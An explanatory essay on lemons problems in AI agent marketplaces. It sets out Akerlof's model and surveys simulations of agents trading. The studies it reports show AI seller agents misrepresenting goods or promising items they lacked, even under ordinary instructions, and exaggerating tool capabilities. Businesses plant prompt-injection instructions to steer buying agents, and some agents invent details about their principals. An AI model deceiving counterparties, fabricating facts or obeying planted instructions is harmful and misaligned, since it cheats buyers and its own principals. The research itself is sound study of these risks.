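# Lemons problems in marketplaces where AI agents trade with one another

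## How hidden quality can empty a market

A lemons problem arises when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers will then pay only what a good of average quality is worth to them. That price is too low for the owners of the best goods, so they stop selling, which lowers the average quality of the goods that remain. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this process can shrink a market or close it, even when every item in it is worth more to some buyer than to its owner. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car, and used cars were his main example.

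The traders in Akerlof's model were people. Companies now build software that shops, haggles and pays on somebody's behalf, and in some markets such software could represent both the buyer and the seller in every deal. Whether good sellers would survive in those markets depends partly on the software and partly on the much older economics of hidden quality.

### Agents, principals and how much they trade

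*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. The principal, a person or firm, receives the goods and pays for them, because agents do not yet have money, rights or liabilities of their own, as the payments writer Birch (2026) points out in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*.

An agent can serve its principal badly without anyone cheating. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the instructions people give an agent to an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down every preference in advance and the agent fills the gaps in its own way. Visa, the card network, sent 22 shopping agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable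 purchase or suggestion, and traces many of the wrong purchases to misread preferences and the agents' failure to ask questions. These failures arise between a principal and its own agent, whereas the lemons problem arises between buyer and seller, though a buying agent that asks poor questions is unlikely to help with it.

In an agent marketplace, AI agents on both sides find each other, negotiate and pay. Anthropic ran a small one, Project Deal, in which its Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Such marketplaces are rare. In June 2026, Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues saw only the "early foundations of agent-to-agent exchange" (*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

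Most of what the trade press calls agentic commerce is an agent buying from an ordinary shop rather than from another agent. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention firm's own network of merchants, found that 80% of agents' orders in the week of Black Friday went through the shop's normal web pages, with the agent filling in the forms as a person would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, a standard way for the shop to give the agent access to its checkout. In both cases the seller need not use an agent, and it is usually a retailer with a reputation to lose. Buyers would have much less of that protection in a market of small, unfamiliar selling agents.

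AI agents still buy relatively little, even from ordinary shops. Stripe, a large payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend a year earlier, and against that total agents would account for around one dollar in 2,000. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts their share of orders at about one in 6,150. The two estimates are roughly similar after adjusting for agents' larger orders, which averaged $218 on Forter's network, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

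Much bigger figures have been published, but most measure AI's influence on sales rather than sales completed by agents. The best-known example is Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, notes that sales an agent completes from end to end are far smaller, and that no major retailer yet publishes them. However, agents' orders on Forter's network were 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season, although a multiple that large implies a tiny starting point. Western figures may also be a poor guide to China, where Ant Group counted more than 120 million transactions through Alipay's AI Pay in one week of February 2026, according to ICT Business's *120 Million AI Pay Transactions in a Single Week*.

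So few agents sell to other agents today that researchers can't directly observe whether lemons drive out good sellers. The evidence has to come from theory, simulations and human markets with similar weaknesses.

### Akerlof's argument

Someone who has owned a car for a year knows things about it that no buyer can see. Good and bad used cars sell for the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart. The owner of a good car cannot get what it is worth, so he or she tends to keep it, while the owner of a lemon is eager to sell.

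If every car is either good or a lemon, the market may lose only the good cars. Akerlof showed that with many grades of quality, trade can stop entirely. Suppose that used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 1,000. A car of quality *q* is worth *q* dollars to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer, so both could gain from the sale of any car. The owner knows *q*, but the buyer knows only the range.

At any price *p* up to 1,000, owners sell only if their car is worth less to them than *p*, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to *p* and average *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that average quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. At prices above 1,000, every owner will sell, but the average quality is only 500, which buyers value at 750. Buyers would therefore overpay at any price, so no cars sell.

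Economists call the process that leads to that result unravelling. Buyers who expect to see the full range of cars offer 750 dollars. Owners of cars above 750 withdraw, the average falls to 375, and buyers cut their offer to about 563. Owners of cars between 563 and 750 then withdraw, and the offer keeps falling by a quarter each round. The tenth offer is about 56 dollars. This happens even though everyone behaves rationally and nobody lies. If buyers could have seen quality, the average sale would have created 250 dollars of value for buyer and seller to share, and all of that is lost.

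Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers. If buyers valued cars at 2.5 times what owners did, the average car on offer at price *p* would be worth 1.25*p* to them, and the whole market would trade. Excluding every car below 200 also revives trade, for cars up to 600. At a price of 600, the cars on offer run from 200 to 600, and buyers value the average car, at 400, at 600. With a floor of 334, every remaining car sells. A market can therefore gain a great deal by excluding only its worst goods and lose as much by admitting them, which matters if an agent with nothing worth selling can open an account for almost nothing.

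Akerlof argued that the cost of a dishonest seller includes both the money the cheated buyer loses and the honest business that never takes place because buyers have learned to expect cheating. He compared this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but noted that the comparison is imperfect because people can presumably tell good coins from bad ones, whereas in the market for lemons only the seller knows the quality of the goods.

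### A market with two qualities

A version with two grades of quality is cruder but easier to work with. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize Akerlof shared that year, sets out such a case in symbols. The example here uses round numbers instead.

A good item is worth 1,000 to a buyer and 800 to its owner, and a bad item is worth 200 to a buyer and 100 to its owner. Both kinds ought to change hands. If buyers could see quality, the two kinds would trade in separate markets, good items for between 800 and 1,000 and bad items for between 100 and 200. Buyers can't see it, so there is a single market with a single price. If a share *s* of the items is bad, an item picked at random is worth on average 1,000 × (1 − *s*) + 200 × *s* = 1,000 − 800*s* to a buyer, and a sensible buyer pays no more than that.

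Owners of good items need at least 800, so they stay only while 1,000 − 800*s* is 800 or more, which means *s* is at most one quarter. If *s* rises above that, they leave, buyers realise that only bad items remain, and the price drops to between 100 and 200.

| Bad items per 100 | Most a buyer will pay for an unknown item | What sells | Value created by trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 920 | everything | 19,000 |
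| 20 | 840 | everything | 18,000 |
| 25 | 800 | everything | 17,500 |
| 30 | 760 | bad items only, at 100 to 200 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 600 | bad items only, at 100 to 200 | 5,000 |

The value created by trade declines gradually until a quarter of the items are bad, then drops sharply. In a market with 75 good items and 25 bad ones, adding one more bad item lowers the most a buyer will pay from 800 to about 794. All 75 sellers of good items then leave the market, and the value created by trade falls from 17,500 to 2,600. Someone watching only prices and sales would have had little warning.

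Trade in bad items continues after the good ones have gone, and it is no longer dishonest, since everybody knows what is for sale. But if bad items are worth nothing to buyers, as when a seller takes the money for a report and sends gibberish, trade stops completely. Buyers then pay at most 1,000 × (1 − *s*), good sellers leave once *s* passes one fifth, and nobody pays for the worthless goods that remain. The limit is lower still if bad items do harm. If a bad piece of software does 1,000 in damage to its buyer, good sellers leave once more than one seller in ten is bad.

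The one-quarter threshold depends on the numbers in this example. In general, it equals the gain from trading a good item (here 200) divided by the difference between what good and bad items are worth to a buyer (here 800), so thin margins make a market fragile. A fee of 40 on each deal would reduce the gain to 160 and the threshold to one fifth. Buyers who dislike risk would also lower the threshold, because they pay less than the average value for an item of uncertain quality.

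While the market still functions, sellers of bad items gain the most. When one fifth of the items are bad and the price is 840, the owner of a good item makes 40 by selling and the owner of a bad one makes 740, which gives owners of bad items a strong incentive to enter the market. Buyers break even on average, gaining 160 on each good item and losing 640 on each bad one. Sellers of good items in effect subsidize sellers of bad ones by accepting 840 for something worth 1,000 to buyers.

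### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

The problem described so far is adverse selection, in which one side knows the quality before the deal and that quality determines who chooses to trade. Akerlof took the term from insurance. People over 65 in the United States had great trouble buying medical insurance, and he asked why the price didn't rise to match the risk. He argued that each rise drives away the healthiest applicants, because applicants know more about their health than the insurer does. He cited a 1956 survey in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Those figures fit his account but don't test it, since losing employer insurance at retirement could produce much the same drop.

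Moral hazard is hidden conduct after the deal. A driver with full insurance may park carelessly. A research agent may take payment for a careful literature search, then run a cheaper model for thirty seconds and send whatever it produces. Inspecting that agent beforehand would not have revealed a defect, because it had none when the buyer picked it. Withholding payment until someone had checked the work might have helped. By contrast, a seller offering a dataset it knows to be five years out of date is hiding a fault that already exists, and a test before purchase could find it.

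The two problems overlap in practice. An agent set up by its operator to take money and deliver nothing cheats after the deal, but the intention to cheat existed beforehand and is another quality hidden from the buyer. If many such agents enter, honest sellers suffer in the same way as the good sellers in the two-quality market. The distinction still matters when judging a safeguard, because even a perfect test of an agent's ability shows little about whether the agent will use that ability once it has the money.

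How much quality stays hidden also depends on the goods. Economists sort them by when the buyer can find out:

- Search goods show their quality before purchase. A cable either has the right plug or it doesn't.
- Experience goods show it in use, as a translation or a restaurant meal does.
- Credence goods may never show it. A client whose systems stay up for a year after a security audit still can't tell whether the auditor was thorough or the client was lucky.

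Search goods cause no lemons problem, because buyers can judge quality before purchase and refuse to pay good prices for bad items. The first buyer of an experience good risks getting a bad one, but learns its quality through use and can warn the next buyer. Buyers of credence goods can't judge quality even after use, so they give later buyers either no warning or an uninformed one, and their positive reviews are weak evidence of quality.

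AI agents can move an item from one group to another. A buying agent that can, with little effort, run a program against a few hundred test cases before paying has turned an experience good into something close to a search good. A second-hand jacket becomes more like an experience good when an agent buys it, because the agent has only the seller's description and perhaps some photographs the seller chose, while a person in the shop can feel the lining.

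### Pooling, separating and the classic remedies

Economists call an outcome pooling when good and bad sellers look alike to buyers and trade on the same terms, and separating when buyers can tell them apart by something the sellers do. The two-quality market pools as long as no more than a quarter of the items are bad. Above that share, good sellers have a strong incentive to distinguish themselves from bad ones.

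It is hard to create a signal of quality that only good sellers will use. Suppose buyers take some badge as proof of quality. They pay up to 1,000 for an item with the badge, but assume the worst about an item without it and pay up to 200. A bad seller gains 800 by having the badge, so it must cost a bad seller more than 800. A good seller can keep the item and enjoy 800 of value, so the badge must cost a good seller less than 200. A line in the listing that reads "high quality, fully tested" costs both kinds of seller the same small amount, so it doesn't help buyers tell them apart. The badge also works only if buyers believe in it. If they ignore it, no seller has a reason to earn it, and buyers then have no reason to start trusting it.

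Four remedies recur in the literature. In signalling, good sellers take an expensive or difficult step that bad sellers would not find worth copying. Michael Spence explained part of the value of a degree this way. In screening, the less informed side offers a choice of terms and learns from what people pick, as insurers do in Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's model with high and low deductibles. With reputation, a seller who cheats today loses sales tomorrow, and Akerlof saw brand names as a way for disappointed customers to retaliate like this. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad item from the buyer to the seller, who knows how large that risk is.

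Akerlof also listed licensing as a remedy, as with doctors and barbers. In a less often quoted passage, he warned that the institutions that cure a lemons problem are seldom small and tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own." A platform that decides which agents count as trustworthy would fit that description.

### What the result needs

A market with uneven quality becomes a lemons market only if several conditions hold, and AI agents affect nearly all of them.

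Hidden quality can empty a market only if sellers know more than buyers. If both sides know equally little, Akerlof points out, goods trade at the price of their expected quality and nobody withdraws. An agent selling code it has never run, for example, may know no more about that code than the buyer does. Many buyers will be disappointed, but sellers with good products don't know they are underpaid, so they have no reason to leave. Buyers also have to be unable to sort the goods before paying. Akerlof's village moneylenders in India could charge 15, 25 or even 50 per cent, when the big city banks' prime rates were 6 to 10, because they knew their borrowers personally. A middleman who borrowed at city rates and lent in the village without that knowledge would attract the people least likely to repay.

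Unravelling also requires buyers to have a fair idea of the average quality and lower their price to match. If half the items in the two-quality market are bad but buying agents believe that only a tenth are, they will pay up to 920 for something worth 600 on average. Good sellers stay and sales are brisk, so the market could look very healthy from the outside, but buyers lose an average of up to 320 per purchase until they learn better or run out of money. This is a different failure from unravelling, and possibly a worse one for the principals concerned.

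Good sellers leave only if they have something better to do with their goods than accept the pooled price. The owner of a sound car can keep driving it, but the owner of a good dataset can sell another copy at almost no cost, so even a low price is better than no sale. If the owner's value in the two-quality case were 300 instead of 800, good sellers would stay until bad items made up seven eighths of the market. This may be the strongest reason to expect markets in digital goods to hold up better than the used-car story suggests, at least for a while. The dataset cost money to build, though, and a seller who can't recover that cost won't build the next one. Good sellers then leave later, and their exit is harder to see. A seller whose work uses up computing time or a person's attention on every order is closer to the used-car owner.

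For the market to empty, the reward for quality must also go mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provides it. In Akerlof's market, a seller who brings in a better car raises the average quality for everyone and gets almost none of the benefit. Sellers keep more of the benefit when buyers can recognise them and come back, but not if they can drop a damaged name and take a new one for free.

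Finally, the market empties only if there are enough bad goods. Akerlof's model and the Academy's version both take the mix of qualities as given, but an agent marketplace has no fixed set of sellers. While the price is 840, a seller gains 740 on an item worth 100 to them, and one operator can run as many selling agents as the platform will admit. Unless entering the market and passing for good costs more than 740, bad sellers have a reason to keep arriving until they make up more than a quarter of all sellers.

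## How deceptive agents get in, and whether buying agents notice

In the two-quality market, good sellers stay only while bad items make up no more than a quarter of those on sale. Whether an agent marketplace stays under such a limit depends largely on how much deceptive agents, which knowingly offer worse goods than they describe, can earn before somebody stops them.

### The deceiver's account

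Suppose a deceptive seller makes *n* sales before the platform closes its account. Each sale brings in the price *p* and costs the seller *c*, the value of the bad item. A cheated buyer manages to prove the deception with probability *k*, and the seller then pays a penalty *S*. A fresh identity costs *F*. Over its lifetime the identity earns

*n*(*p* − *c* − *kS*) − *F*

When one fifth of the items in the two-quality market are bad, *p* is 840 and *c* is 100. Suppose that one cheated buyer in ten can prove it, the penalty is 1,000 and a new identity costs 50. The platform closes an account at the first proven complaint, so a deceptive seller makes ten sales on average under each identity. With an expected penalty of 100 per sale, the seller earns 10 × (840 − 100 − 100) − 50, or 6,350, per identity. An honest seller makes 40 on each good item and would need about 160 sales to earn as much.

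The total depends much more on the chance of proof than on the cost of an identity. Raising that cost tenfold, to 500, only reduces the total to 5,900. Doubling the chance of proof to one in five reduces it to 2,650, because it halves the number of sales and doubles the expected penalty on each. If the only penalty is refunding the 840, the identity stays profitable until about five in six cheated buyers prove their case.

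As long as a deceptive identity earns anything, someone has a reason to open another. Each new one adds bad items and lowers the price for everyone, but not by enough to stop entry before the one-quarter threshold, where the price is still 800 and an identity still earns 5,950. Beyond that threshold, the good sellers leave and the deceivers lose most of their profit. A single operator running all the deceptive accounts might stop just short of a quarter to protect the business, but competing operators have no reason to hold back, because another would take their place.

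Deceivers stop entering before the threshold only if the expected penalty and identity cost per sale, *kS* + *F*/*n*, is at least 700, the price of 800 minus the cost of 100. If it were 800, entry would stop when one item in eight was bad, and at 900 no deceiver would enter. In the example it is 105. Each identity would make fewer sales as more deceivers competed, which would raise *F*/*n*, but with *F* at 50, the identity cost would be only 50 per sale even if each identity made a single sale.

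### What language models change

Language models lower *c* most when the good is text, code or data, because using one to produce something that looks like a market report costs almost nothing. They can also write a different listing for every buyer who asks.

Agents raise *n* because each one can hold many conversations at once. If a platform takes two days to act on a complaint, *n* is whatever the account can sell in two days. One operator can also run many personas with different names, histories and writing styles (Sybil identities), so closing one account leaves the others trading. Agents also lower *F*. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, a banned person can open additional accounts, and a model can reword the old listings so that nothing in the text connects the two accounts.

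The effect on *k* is harder to predict. It is hard to prove that fluent, plausible work is bad, especially for credence goods, but agents can also keep a complete record of what the seller promised. The penalty *S* probably changes least. It affects only an operator who can be found and has something to lose.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, give some idea of how much sellers gain by deception. They simulated three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents and goods drawn from eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, they put each of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week, under either ordinary instructions or orders to exploit other traders. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these models agreed to as sellers went through even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. Under orders to exploit, the share was 33.4%,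 and for GPT-5.4 it was 55.5%. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly from items the sellers had never held, for which *c* is zero.

A deal in that market counted as complete only when the buyer's agent also confirmed it, so a buying agent had approved every one of those sales. The rules made this easy, because shipped goods had no inspection step and the platform did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. But nobody had told the sellers in the 15.4% group to cheat, and all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers under ordinary instructions. Deceptive sellers have some cover because a buyer who receives nothing may be unable to tell whether the seller was dishonest or just confused.

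### The case that hidden quality will shrink

Buyers will have agents too, which could make deception much harder. Shahidi and colleagues list used cars, insurance and legal services among the markets where agents are likely to catch on first, because one side knows more than the other. An agent can read every review, cross-check several sources and spot discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. It can ask many sellers for quotes at once and keep negotiating for months. It might also draw on the experience of millions of earlier transactions, so that someone who buys a house once a decade could bargain like someone who buys one every day. Shahidi and colleagues also expect capable agents to resist advertising that carries no information. If agents consistently send business to better sellers, producers have more reason to invest in quality.

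In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) start from the effort of communicating. People stay with a mediocre tax preparer because explaining their finances to a new one is tedious. An agent that already knows the finances can explain them to fifty preparers and question each one. Reliable feedback on who did good work then replaces attention as the scarce resource. Buyers' agents could supply some of that feedback by writing reviews based on how satisfied their principals were.

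Even imperfect checks could help a lot. Suppose a buying agent's checks catch 80% of bad items and never reject a good one. If half of the 100 items on sale are bad, 50 good items and 10 bad ones pass, so one in six of the items that pass is bad. With these checks, the two-quality market would keep working until 62.5% of all items were bad, instead of 25%. Deceivers would also lose 80% of their sales, and each failed attempt would give somebody a chance to report them.

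Shahidi and colleagues note that price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, although many economists had expected easier search to eliminate them. They expect firms to respond to capable agents by obscuring prices in more elaborate ways, and they mention fake listings as a problem that platforms already have. Rothschild and colleagues expect more one-off purchases and fewer long relationships between customers and businesses, which would weaken sellers' incentive to avoid cheating in order to keep customers.

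The optimistic argument works only if the buying agent has evidence written by someone other than the seller and looks at more than one seller. Experiments give some reason to doubt that either condition holds.

### What buying agents did when sellers misled them

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of these was worth nothing. The buying agent could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay. It had to ask businesses about prices and extras.

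When the search tool returned the three best matches, several models came close to the best possible result for their customers, which supports the optimists. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that its customers still ended up worse off than with a short list.

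In the manipulation trials, some businesses put false or hostile material in their descriptions. There were five tactics and an honest control:

- fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- fake popularity, such as "50,000+ satisfied customers" and invented reviews
- warnings of food poisoning at competitors
- a planted instruction telling customers' agents to choose this business
- a stronger planted instruction, dressed up as an emergency, with invented scandals about rivals

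The last two are prompt injections, text disguised as an instruction to the agent reading it. The table shows the results for five of the buying models and how often each accepted the first proposal it received.

| Buying agent's model | Fake credentials and popularity | Planted instructions | Accepted the first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost no effect | almost no effect | 93.3% |
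| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | some effect from the strong version | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | some effect | all payments went to the manipulator | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | clear effect | all payments went to the manipulator | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | clear effect | all payments went to the manipulator | 100% |

A sixth model, Qwen3-14B, made so few payments that its results mean little. Bansal and colleagues place GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, although a chart caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are all more than a year old, and the strongest already ignored the tactics almost completely. But the tactics were crude, and an agent that ignores a fake Michelin badge may still believe a seller that calmly overstates what it will deliver.

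Quieter claims do influence buying agents. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two closely matched headphones or coffee machines, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time in six test conditions. The effects looked equally strong, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On an item priced at 840, that would be an extra 13 to 180 for a line such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." Giving weight to popularity is reasonable if the claim is true, but the agents could not check it. Most of the models were fairly old, with GPT-4o as the main reference.

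*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of current buying agents. The researchers took ten real software tools that claim to collect data from Amazon and ten that claim to collect it from Instagram. Before the market opened, they tested which of 360 questions about its platform each tool could answer. Among the Amazon tools, the best could answer 92% and four could answer none. Each tool was then given an AI seller, which rewrote the tool's description before each of 19 rounds and was instructed only to get the tool chosen more often. The buying agents, running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone.

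The buying agents got answers to 87% to 89% of the Amazon questions when tools had the vendors' original descriptions. All five models that Tang and colleagues used as sellers began to advertise data that their tools mostly failed to return. Four exaggerated only mildly, and their buyers never ended more than seven percentage points worse off than they started. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exaggerated much more. About half of what its descriptions claimed was missing from the sample output the seller could see, and sellers copied the most popular descriptions until all the descriptions were much the same.

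Buyers' success on Amazon then fell to about 30%, compared with 28% for picking at random. The best tool's share of choices dropped from about 63% to 11%. Tools that could answer almost nothing, which no buyer had chosen at the start, received between a quarter and two fifths of the choices on the two platforms. Good sellers had lost nearly all the benefit of being good. This is pooling, and Tang and colleagues themselves compare it to Akerlof's work. It isn't unravelling, because they fixed the price and no seller could leave.

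Sixteen of the 20 markets held up because the selling agents were restrained in their claims. The four that failed had the same buying agents, and using strong models there made no difference. Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions, asking them to claim only what their tools return, made even Gemini's exaggeration mild. A deceiver would leave that sentence out and could choose the model that exaggerates most.

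The experiment also lacked nearly everything that Shahidi and colleagues rely on. Buyers saw no seller names, reviews or usage records, could not try a tool before choosing, and started each question with no memory of the last. One of the useless tools was a database of seller contacts posing as a product-data tool, and one trial run would have exposed it. The result is therefore little evidence that deception would work on agents that can test goods or consult independent records. But it does suggest that reading sellers' descriptions more carefully won't be enough.

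### Paying for speed

Magentic Marketplace also revealed a weakness that sellers can exploit without lying. Buying agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smallest, at 4.5 times, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business's place in the search results mattered far less to the stronger models.

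An agent that takes the first acceptable offer wastes its main advantage, which is that it can easily wait for more offers. Taking the first one may be right for a person whose time is valuable.

Accepting the first proposal also removes the reward for quality. A better product, a guarantee or a long record of honest dealing doesn't raise a seller's chance of a sale, because the buyer never compares offers. A bad item costs its seller 700 less than a good one, so at the same price a deceiver has 700 more to spend on answering quickly. A deceiver who never intends to deliver can also reply at once, without checking its stock as an honest seller may need to. Running several accounts increases its chance of being first. If ten accounts reply equally fast and one deceiver runs eight of them, it can expect about 80% of the orders that go to the first reply.

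Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these trials on 2026 models, and the closest newer evidence is mixed. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels. Five small or older models picked the first one listed 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered, while the other 23 gave at least some weight to price or quality. In the *Toolflation* markets, buying agents chose the first-listed tool 8% to 25% of the time when descriptions differed (chance would be 10%), but 61% to 79% of the time once the descriptions had converged. These agents seem to fall back on list order when they have no better basis for choosing. In both studies, the agents saw all the options at once, so neither shows whether they would wait for a slower seller.

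First offers still affect newer agents in other ways. In the simulated trading of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer anchored the opening offers of traders on both sides of the market. Training may make agents less swayed by first offers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a selling agent focused on the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and so never discovered that another buyer could pay $40.11. After training, the agent treated opening bids as uninformative and captured 84.7% of the available gain, up from 1.5%. Buying agents could presumably learn something similar. A platform could also collect proposals for a minute and deliver them together, which would remove the advantage of arriving first without any change to the agents.

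### The quality of one's own agent

The experiments described so far used simulated customers, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office were given $100 each to spend, and each told Claude in an interview of less than ten minutes what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

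Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. The same owner sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

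The people concerned didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest level of awareness, and a couple of dollars on a second-hand item is easy to overlook. Even so, the prices show a clear disadvantage that the fairness ratings don't reflect.

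Everyone in the market worked for the same company and would meet the other party in person, so the market can't show how such agents would cope with deceivers. One participant asked for gentle bargaining because the others were coworkers. The agent selling the folding bike volunteered that the bike was about ten years old and needed work. Some agents invented details about their principals' lives, including a recent house move, and Anthropic treats this as a warning about running such a market without further safeguards. Among strangers, an invented detail about the goods could mislead a buyer.

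Project Deal points to a second hidden quality in agent marketplaces, that of the buyer's own agent. A buyer may be unable to judge either the seller's goods or the agent it has sent to inspect them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, add that users may not know whose interests their agent serves, since its developer, a platform or an advertiser could have shaped its behaviour without their knowledge.

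A familiar brand name is only a limited guide to how an agent will buy. Kireyev found that average spending on identical hotel choices ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model valued an extra point of review score almost five times as highly as the largest. Neither is necessarily a worse buyer, but a principal who had not tested them would not know which kind they had hired. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance and expect people to worry, rightly, that developers will tune agents to the benchmarks.

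The market for buying agents could therefore become a lemons market itself, which would undercut the hope that these agents will protect people from bad sellers. A provider whose agent questions ten sellers and tests their goods has to pay for the computing time. If customers can't see the difference, a competitor whose agent accepts the first offer can charge less and win those customers.

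## Simulated agent markets with hidden quality

In the *Toolflation* experiment, exaggerated descriptions took away nearly all of good sellers' advantage, but Tang and colleagues fixed the price and kept every seller in the market. Other researchers have built markets in which prices can move and buyers can walk away. Such a market collapses if trade stops or only bad goods still sell. It contracts if fewer deals take place but good sellers stay. Trade can also continue at full volume while buyers pay more than the goods are worth to them, which a count of completed sales would not show.

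Wang and colleagues simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents and ordered 20 of them to exploit the others. Across 15 runs, the deals those 20 agreed to as sellers rose from 916 to 1,109, while the share of their deals that the platform recorded as complete fell only from 86% to 83%. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that any buyer who had inspected an item would have refused it if it was missing or worse than described. On that basis, completed deals fell from 70% to 56%, and exploiting others earned $18.18 a week, only slightly more than the $17.65 earned by trading normally.

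### One deceiver with many accounts

Agent Bazaar, a simulation framework released in May 2026, includes a market that more closely resembles Akerlof's. Twelve selling agents offer used cars to twelve buying agents over 50 steps. The cars come in four grades, from poor, which typically sell for $2,500 to $9,000, to mint, which sell for $42,500 to $50,000. At each step, a buyer sees up to five listings, each with a price and a written description, and may bid for one car or pass. The cars are experience goods because buyers learn a car's quality only after buying it. They then vote the seller up or down.

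One deceptive agent runs zero, three, six or nine of the twelve seller accounts and varies its writing style between them. Every account starts with a rating of 0.8. When one of the agent's accounts falls below 0.3, the agent retires it and opens a new one at 0.8 for free. Buyers can see the ratings in half of the runs.

The deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue when it had three accounts. When it had nine, which made up three quarters of the sellers, it took between 10% and 17%, and the three honest sellers took the rest. Buyers also became more cautious, and the number of bids fell from about ten per step to about six.

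Buyers' welfare fell too. A buyer who pays $27,500, the bottom of the usual range for a good car, and receives a poor one worth at most $9,000 loses at least $18,500. A few such purchases can cancel the gains from many honest sales.

The market shrank and buyers suffered some harm, but it was far from collapsing. In the two-quality market, all the good sellers leave once more than a quarter of the items are bad. In this simulation, honest sellers kept most of the revenue even when 75% of the accounts were deceptive, probably because the buying agents could tell many deceptive listings from honest ones, so the market never fully pooled.

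The fall in bids may be partly due to the loss of honest sellers. The number of sellers stayed at twelve, so each account given to the deceiver replaced an honest seller, and going from zero to nine deceptive accounts cut the number of honest sellers from twelve to three. Buyers would probably have bid less often in a market with three sellers even if nobody had lied. If each seller has one listing and buyers see five at random, about one buyer in six would see no car from an honest seller. A run with three honest sellers and no deceiver would have separated the effect of having fewer honest sellers from the effect of deception.

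The same substitution hides what happens to honest sellers. Each would get about a twelfth of the revenue in the clean market, and each got at least 28% in the flooded one. Even with fewer bids, an honest seller probably earned about twice as much in the flooded market because nine competitors had gone, whereas in Akerlof's market bad sellers leave good ones worse off.

The researchers also tried to make the buyers more careful. Their Skeptical Guardian prompt gives a buying agent the usual price range for each grade, warns it that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and tells it to pass if nothing looks like good value. The prompt improved results, but not reliably under harder conditions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewarding it for spotting deceptive listings, for its own gains and for the health of the market.

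The trained model detected 92% of deceptive listings, a modest improvement on the 88% it detected before training. During training, the deceiver's share of accounts grew from three to about seven of the twelve. The model also bought an honest car only 17% to 33% of the time. If all twelve buyers had behaved like that, honest sellers would have sold a total of two to four cars per step. Scepticism protects an individual buyer, but if every buyer were this sceptical, the market could shrink about as much as it does from fraud.

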